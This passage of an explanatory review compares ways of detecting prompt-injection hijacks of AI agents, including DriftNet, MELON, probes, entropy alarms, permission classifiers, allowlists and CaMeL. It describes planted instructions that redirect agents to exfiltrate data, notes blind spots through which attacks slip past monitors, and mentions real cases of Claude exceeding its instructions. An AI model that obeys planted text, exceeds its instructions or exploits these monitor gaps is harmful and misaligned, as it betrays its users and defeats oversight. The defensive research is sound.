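For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid sequences. For example, an agent that should look up new music closes the music app halfway through. The detector's F1 score was 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other, and the published results imply that it flagged about 5% of valid sequences. Detectors that averaged all the steps before looking for outliers scored below 0.70, because one wrong step barely changes an average. Computing entropy over a long window similarly dilutes a hijacked step.

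Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, the benchmark that Zavrak used. However, Advani included no benign sessions from RAS-Eval. The networks had been trained on two other collections, so they may have flagged these sessions partly because they came from a different source. The F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more.

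### DriftNet

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports the best published results on hijacks of only one or two steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained the DriftNet detector on AgentDrift, their synthetic collection. It estimates whether a session contains a successful injection and labels every step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection, so an operator can see where the attack entered and which actions to undo.

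For each step, an existing language model turns the tool name, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the result into 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four features that compare the arguments with the user's known world (their employer and contacts). Three describe email addresses, including whether any are outside that world, and the fourth indicates whether the arguments contain an outside web address. In the loan-fee session described earlier, these features stay at zero for the step that returns the false policy and change at the next step, when the agent registers the outside address.

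A small transformer then processes the 772 numbers for each step. For each step, it calculates a weight for every other step, earlier or later, and combines their information using those weights, so it can connect a hijacked step with an instruction the agent read several steps before. One output averages the steps to classify the whole session, and the other labels each step.

The two outputs are trained together on labelled attacks. Failed injections account for 2.1% of steps, so an error on one counts about 35 times as much in training as an error on a benign step. The selected network has 1.8 million parameters, which is very small for a language-processing system.

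Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on AgentDrift's task-disjoint split, in which no task template appears in both the training and test data. DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.983 on 1,722 test sessions. The table compares it with the six-feature classifier described earlier, which they retrained on the same split.

| Type of session | Flagged by the simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
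| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Benign | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Failed attack | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet missed 12 attacks, eight of which were delayed executions. In 11 of the 12, the agent took an internal action, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so no outside address revealed the attack. In nine, the result that supposedly carried the injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests a fault in the data. A lower threshold would not have helped much, since DriftNet gave 11 of the missed sessions a probability of attack below 0.12.

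### What else DriftNet could have learned

The researchers generated all the data with a single language model and unintentionally left a clue to which sessions are attacks. Each session has a fictional user with an employer and contacts. In four of the five domains, several generation jobs started at the same time and created separate sets of users, so most users appear in only one type of session. A detector could learn that a particular name usually means an attack.

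Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured this leak with a simple lookup that predicts each test session's label from the most common label for the same user in the training data. On the default split, the lookup was correct for 86.1% of sessions, compared with 55.8% for always predicting "no attack". On the task-disjoint split, which DriftNet used, the figures were 86.9% and 55.0%, so the training and test data evidently still shared users.

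DriftNet's four added features contain no names, but the text it processes does. The leak still can't explain the whole result, because DriftNet classified 98.5% of the task-disjoint test sessions correctly. The email domain is a useful check because all types of session share the same 47 users, and the lookup was right only 47.7% of the time on the default split. DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.990 for email on the task-disjoint split.

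The agent's written reasoning may provide another clue. In partial hijacks, Pinjari and Saint-Germain required the agent to explain what had gone wrong when it returned to the user's task. In failed attacks, it had to give a specific reason for refusing, and these explanations averaged 54 words. DriftNet could therefore recognise many of these sessions from the agent's explanations. A monitor of a commercial agent might not have them, because the leading providers typically withhold the raw reasoning. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not report results without the reasoning.

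They argue that the leak cannot explain the step labels, since the user doesn't change during a session. But the injection's position is also predictable. It is at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in nearly all partial and delayed ones. A detector that recognised the type of attack could use this pattern to find the injection in about 95% of attacked sessions across the whole collection, compared with DriftNet's 98.7% on its test set. In four domains, the user's name would often reveal the type of attack.

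To control for the leak, Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names and addresses with neutral labels, or keeping all of each user's data in either the training set or the test set. They left both tests of DriftNet to future work. Until someone runs them and also tries DriftNet on recordings of real agents, its scores are weak evidence that it would detect hijacks in practice.

### Rerunning the agent without the task

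MELON requires no training on past sessions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, started from the idea that a hijacked agent's next call depends mainly on the planted instruction and hardly at all on the user's request:

*P*(call | request, tool results) ≈ *P*(call | tool results).

The defence tests this before each proposed call runs:

1. It gives the same model the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
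2. It stores any tool calls that the model proposes. The rerun may reach the attacker's call earlier than the real agent, which is still working on the user's task.
3. It converts the real agent's proposed call and the stored calls into numbers that reflect their meaning. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent.

In the contract example, the agent would read the planted instruction during the rerun and propose sending the contract to the outsider, which matches its call in the original run. If the manager had asked the agent to send the contract to her lawyer, nothing in the rerun would prompt it to do so. MELON can therefore distinguish two calls that have the same form in a log.

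Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four ways of phrasing the injection. With GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, and the rate for the most effective phrasing from 51.03% to 0.95%. The comparison has to focus on the tool calls, because the two runs often made the same call but worded the accompanying text differently. When the researchers compared that text too, the attack success rate for the most effective phrasing was 17.33%.

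The defence also stopped legitimate work. It raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 user tasks, and GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks. They may be right, but the defence would still make the agent less useful to someone who keeps a to-do list online.

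The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages many reruns with different neutral tasks. If the average scores for benign and hijacked calls each lie 0.2 from the threshold, 100 reruns would give an error rate of at most *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The guarantee assumes the reruns make independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time.

Of 66 successful attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% did their harm through the agent's answer to the user, without a harmful tool call. An entropy monitor would miss these too. MELON would probably also struggle when planted text supplies a false fact instead of a command. In the marketplace case with the false refund amount, the agent issues a refund because the user's task requires it, and only the amount comes from the attacker. MELON's rerun, which leaves out the user's task, might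 not propose a refund.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In the earlier study of nine open-weight models on banking tasks, Zhu and colleagues (a different team from MELON's) trained probes to distinguish hijacked runs from normal ones. Immediately after the model received the tool result containing the injection, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00 and detected 86% to 100% of the hijacked runs at a 5% false-positive rate.

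The probes did worse when the model was about to make the call. For Qwen3-14B, detection at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 97% to 53%. This may be because the earlier probe detects the planted text rather than the model's decision to obey it. Three of the nine models obeyed every injection, so their normal runs presumably contained no planted text. A probe for one of these models could score perfectly just by detecting that text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's DriftNet paper cites a study which found that near-perfect probe scores can come from irrelevant differences between the two sets of runs.

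### The entropy of the next action

A model's output probabilities provide another kind of entropy. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied a customer-service agent that can call any of 16 tools or reply to the user. They calculated the entropy −Σ *π_j* log *π_j*, where *π_j* is the probability the model gives to action *j* of these 17.

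Next-action entropy uses the same formula as the entropy of logged calls, but it measures the model's uncertainty at one moment instead of the variety in a log. If the office manager's agent is certain at every step, its next-action entropy is always zero. Its log can still have an entropy of 1.85 bits, because the agent searches, reads, sends and uses the calendar at different times.

The customer-service agent, which ran on Qwen3-8B, usually had a low next-action entropy, meaning that one action was far more likely than the rest. The median after a correct tool result was about 0.007 bits, out of a possible 4.09. Xu and colleagues then replaced one result with an error message or falsified one field in it. A false order status sometimes raised the entropy sharply, in one case by 1.7 bits. A false payment identifier barely changed the entropy at steps where it had been near zero, and it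 never changed the most likely action in the 16 cases where the entropy had been higher.

The direction of a change was often more informative than its size. When an error message changed the most likely action, the new action was usually to read the data again, whereas a false order status more often led to an action that altered data. The tests show that a model can act on false information with complete confidence, but they do not measure how well next-action entropy detects hijacking, because they used faulty data rather than planted instructions.

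The banking study by Zhu and colleagues did involve planted instructions, and measured the model's uncertainty about the next word. Hijacked and normal runs began with similar uncertainty and diverged in later turns. However, in 89% to 100% of hijacked runs, depending on the model, the agent made the attacker's call in the next step after reading the injection. A monitor that waited for the uncertainty to grow would often be too late to prevent the harm.

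### Access and cost

MELON and the probes can act before a call runs. DriftNet, as published, analyses completed sessions, although its designers expect it could also score a session in progress. The methods also differ in what data a company must collect and how much computing they need.

| Method | Access needed | Learns from | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of tool names | Tool names | Normal sessions | Counting |
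| Sequence database | Tool names in order | Normal sessions | Table lookups |
| TraceAegis | Order, arguments and results | Normal sessions | Language-model calls to write and check rules |
| Trajectory Guard | User's request and text of the steps | Valid sequences, plus altered ones to set the threshold | 32 ms per session on a graphics processor, 161 ms without one |
| DriftNet | Arguments, results, agent's reasoning and user's contacts | Attacks with a label on every step | One pass through a text encoder and a small network |
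| MELON | User's request, all tool results and control of the running agent | No training | About twice as many model calls |
| Probe | Hidden states | Labelled hijacked and normal runs | A small calculation at each check |
| Next-action entropy | Probabilities for every possible action | Normal runs, to set a threshold | A small calculation at each step |

A company that runs an open-weight model can read the hidden states and probabilities itself. A company that uses a closed model usually has to rely on the provider, which can run such checks internally, as Anthropic does with its probes on tool results.

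## How many alarms would be false, and what is the monitor good for?

In the hypothetical week of 1,000 sessions, 2% were hijacked and about three in four alarms were false. If hijacks were rarer, a larger share of alarms would be false.

### The base-rate problem

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed that a small computer network produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the one in 100,000 he thought necessary.

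For an agent, the precision of a detector is

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*),

where π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, *R* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Zavrak's XGBoost detector, which read the content of tool calls, had a detection rate of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. Suppose a company applies it to a million sessions, 100 of them hijacked. It finds about 93 hijacks and flags 0.071 × 999,900, or about 71,000, benign sessions. Its precision is 0.13%, or one real hijack in about 770 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about three years.

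For at least half the alarms to be real, there could be no more false alarms than the 93 true ones. That requires a false-positive rate of at most 92.7/999,900, or 0.0093%, which is about one in 10,800 benign sessions.

Nobody has published the true share of hijacked sessions, so the 100 in a million is only an illustration. The table applies the same detection rate to other shares.

| Share of sessions hijacked | Precision at a 7.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for half the alarms to be real |
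|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.093% |
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.0093% |

In Zavrak's main dataset, 86% of sessions contain an attack, and at that share the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. Showing that a detector had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.0093% would also be hard. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, a test would need about 32,000 benign sessions to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, and Zavrak's main dataset has 605 benign sessions.

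Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of several detectors at low attack rates. Their classifier based on behaviour and tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. Its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were the suspicious-looking hard negatives.

Even a better detector would raise mostly false alarms if hijackings are rare. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor in which a language model compares each call with the user's request. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of benign ones on AgentDojo. At those rates, 32% of its alarms would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked, but only 0.23% would be if one in 10,000 were.

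Shavit's behavioural detector caught roughly 10% of hijacks at a 5% false-positive rate. In the million sessions, it would catch about ten hijacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms. An alarm would raise the chance that a session was hijacked from one in 10,000 to only about one in 5,000.

Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, since nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

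### Harmless activity that looks like an attack

Random variation is not the main source of false alarms. For the email agent with four tools, a *G* threshold of about 21 would in theory limit chance alarms to one window in 10,800, and the hijack with 60 extra emails scores 47. The trouble is that ordinary events can score just as high:

| Harmless event | What the monitor registers | What would explain it |
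|---|---|---|
| The manager has 60 invitations sent | Sends rise from 40 to 100, and *G* is 47 | Her request |
| The calendar fails and the agent retries 30 times | Calendar calls rise from 20 to 50, and *G* is 27 | Error codes and identical arguments |
| A new project starts | Unfamiliar recipients, folders and perhaps tools | The project's contact list |
| The provider updates the model | A different mix of tools or session length in every agent at once | The version number |

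The invitations produce the same tool counts as the 60-email hijack. If one window in 1,000 contained a bulk mailing, a million windows would produce 1,000 false alarms from this cause alone. The retry loop and the model update are easier to rule out, because a log can record error codes and version numbers without storing private text.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) measured one cause of false alarms by testing a detector of poisoned agent memory on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents had to email a project status report to the team. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking up the project in memory was optional and 57.6% when it was required. It flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, even though that is a sensible way to write a status report.

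Detectors that read content have similar problems. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), ProtectAI v2, which detects injected instructions, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. If each alarm stopped the agent, 69.1% of tasks would not finish. Another detector flagged none of the same results. A company therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on its own agents' work rather than rely on a rate from somebody else's data.

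### Budgets and allowlists

Simpler controls can stop some of the same hijacks without a statistical baseline. The table compares them with a relative-entropy alarm on tool names, set at the earlier *G* threshold of 16.3. The entries are worked examples and inferences from each design, not test results. The last column covers CaMeL, an agent design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions.

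| Hijack | Relative entropy | Budget of 60 sends per window | Recipient allowlist | Human approval of writes | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 extra emails to a stranger | Alarm after 33 | Stops after 20 | Stops the first | Stops the first if the person notices | Stops the first |
| Contract forwarded to a stranger | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped if the person notices | Stopped |
| Requested email redirected to a stranger | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Stopped if the person notices | Stopped if a policy covers recipients |
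| Wrong refund to the right buyer | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped if the person checks the order | Probably missed |
| Urgent email marked as read | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped if the person notices | Call stopped, but the summary may still omit the email |

A budget limits how often an agent may call a tool. The email agent sends about 40 emails per window, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 if calls are independent, so it would rarely reach 60 by chance. The budget would interrupt the bulk mailing, but the manager could approve a higher limit for that task. A general limit on all calls is much weaker. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that allows each agent 100 requests a minute, so the agent could send all 60 emails in the first minute.

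An allowlist of recipients can block a single call, but it must cover every field that can carry data out. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a malicious tool whose description contains an instruction to add the attacker's address to the blind-copy field of the agent's emails. This attack leaves the main recipient and the tool counts unchanged.

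An allowlist also flags legitimate new contacts, such as the new law firm. When asked, the manager would need only a few seconds to answer, because she knows whether she asked for the email. An analyst who received an entropy alarm the next day would have to work that out from the log.

### Approval by people and by a classifier

The manager could also approve every email, deletion or payment herself. This would work if she read each request carefully, but people seem to stop doing so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In an experiment, a research firm replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

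The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an alternative to manual approval. Even so, the decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of single actions. They may have rejected many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but people may well pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

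Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a language model approve or block actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, need no check.
2. For other calls, a fast classifier compares the call with the user's messages. It doesn't receive tool results, so an instruction planted there can't influence it directly.
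3. If the fast classifier objects, a slower one reasons about the same call and makes the final decision.
4. If the slower one blocks the call, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two classifiers together blocked 0.4%. Together they missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the classifiers did not check file edits.

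Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. An entropy monitor that records only tool calls also lacks the user's messages.

The 0.4% rate is per call, not per session. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 25 calls would have a 9.5% chance of at least one block, and a session of 101 calls a 33% chance. Gusto, a corporate customer, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. This rate is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm, and nobody has to investigate it. The same rate would overwhelm an analyst who had to review every alarm.

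The evidence on prompt injection is less informative. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without such safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL removes the attacker's influence over which tools the agent calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the design as using two language models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short Python program, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't change the program.

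For the manager's request, the program would find and read the thread, have the quarantined model summarise it, and return the summary. The planted instruction would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The program contains no step that sends email, so it would not send the contract.

If the user did ask for an email, the attacker might try to change the recipient. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before every tool call, so it can block an address that came from an untrusted message. The same paper reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

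The design still requires someone to rebuild the agent around it and write the policies. Like MELON, it works poorly for tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. A false fact could still do harm if the program has a legitimate reason to use it. In the marketplace case, the program would issue a refund anyway, and only a policy requiring the amount to come from the order record would prevent a refund of the wrong amount.

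### Privacy

A company may be unable to store the text of its agents' calls because the text contains medical records, customers' messages or employees' mail. Zavrak notes that metadata may then be the only option, despite the AUROC of 0.640. Budgets and entropy alarms on tool names can run without the calls' arguments, whereas allowlists, human approval and CaMeL need at least some of them.

Metadata can reveal private information, since a record of recipients and times could show that an employee had been writing to a recruiter. A keyed hash would let a monitor recognise a new recipient without storing the address. An automatic check can also read a call's arguments when the call is made and store only its decision. Where the rules allow such checks, a company can run an allowlist without storing anyone's mail, which weakens the privacy argument for relying on tool names alone.

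### What companies deploy and advise in 2026

Several companies now sell monitoring based on an agent's normal behaviour. Microsoft's identity service builds a baseline for each agent and flags unusual events, such as access to unfamiliar resources or a spike in sign-ins. These detections are all offline, so they cannot stop the action that triggered them.

For blocking, Microsoft uses separate checks on individual calls. Its Defender software inspects each action by an agent built in Copilot Studio before the action runs. If Defender finds something suspicious, it blocks the tool call, notifies the user and creates an alert for the security team (Microsoft, 2026).

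Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar combination. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes a service that compares the use of AI models with a baseline for each identity or account. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists an alarm, with low severity by default, for unusual amounts of text going into or out of a model, which may mean that someone is running up the customer's bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced real-time checks on the inputs and outputs of agents' actions.

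The security company Exabeam comes closest to monitoring the pattern of tool calls. Its *Agent Behavior Analytics* lists unusual tool-call sequences among the behaviour it detects. Chelmo (2026), in *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics*, emphasises first-time events, such as a user's first violation of an AI safety rule. Chelmo writes that this approach reduces noise, without giving a false-alarm rate.

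Measured false-alarm rates are rare. Like Anthropic, Yuan and colleagues published one, for the AEGIS firewall, which flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that resembled a known attack because they contained "or". The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a test set built from known techniques and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

Other guidance includes no measurements. CrowdStrike recommends a baseline for each agent, along with strict limits on arguments, file paths and network destinations. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the monitoring company Splunk, Sharad warns that judging agents by human baselines could cause a flood of false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation could hide real anomalies. AWS advises customers to let baselines adapt as agents change. It also suggests that no single component should combine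 access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. That separation would have prevented the contract hijack regardless of the agent's tool counts.

### Uses for an entropy alarm

If entropy monitoring performed like Shavit's detector, it would be a poor first filter for choosing which sessions get a more careful check. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 95% of sessions would skip the careful check, but so would about 90 of the 100 hijacked ones. Anthropic's first classifier suits this role because it misses only 1.8% of the synthetic data thefts.

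Entropy and relative entropy are better suited to detecting large changes that matter whether or not there is an attacker, such as a retry loop that wastes money or a model update that doubles an agent's use of shell commands. Both would be false alarms in a search for hijacks, but the agent's operator would want to know about them. The same statistics can also reveal a burst of calls to a tool that has no budget, or a small change across many agents if the company pools their logs.

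A company can also use the baseline to set the simpler controls, once someone has checked that the baseline period contained no attack. It can base the email budget on how many emails the agent normally sends, remove the tools the agent never used and draw up the first allowlist from the domains it writes to.
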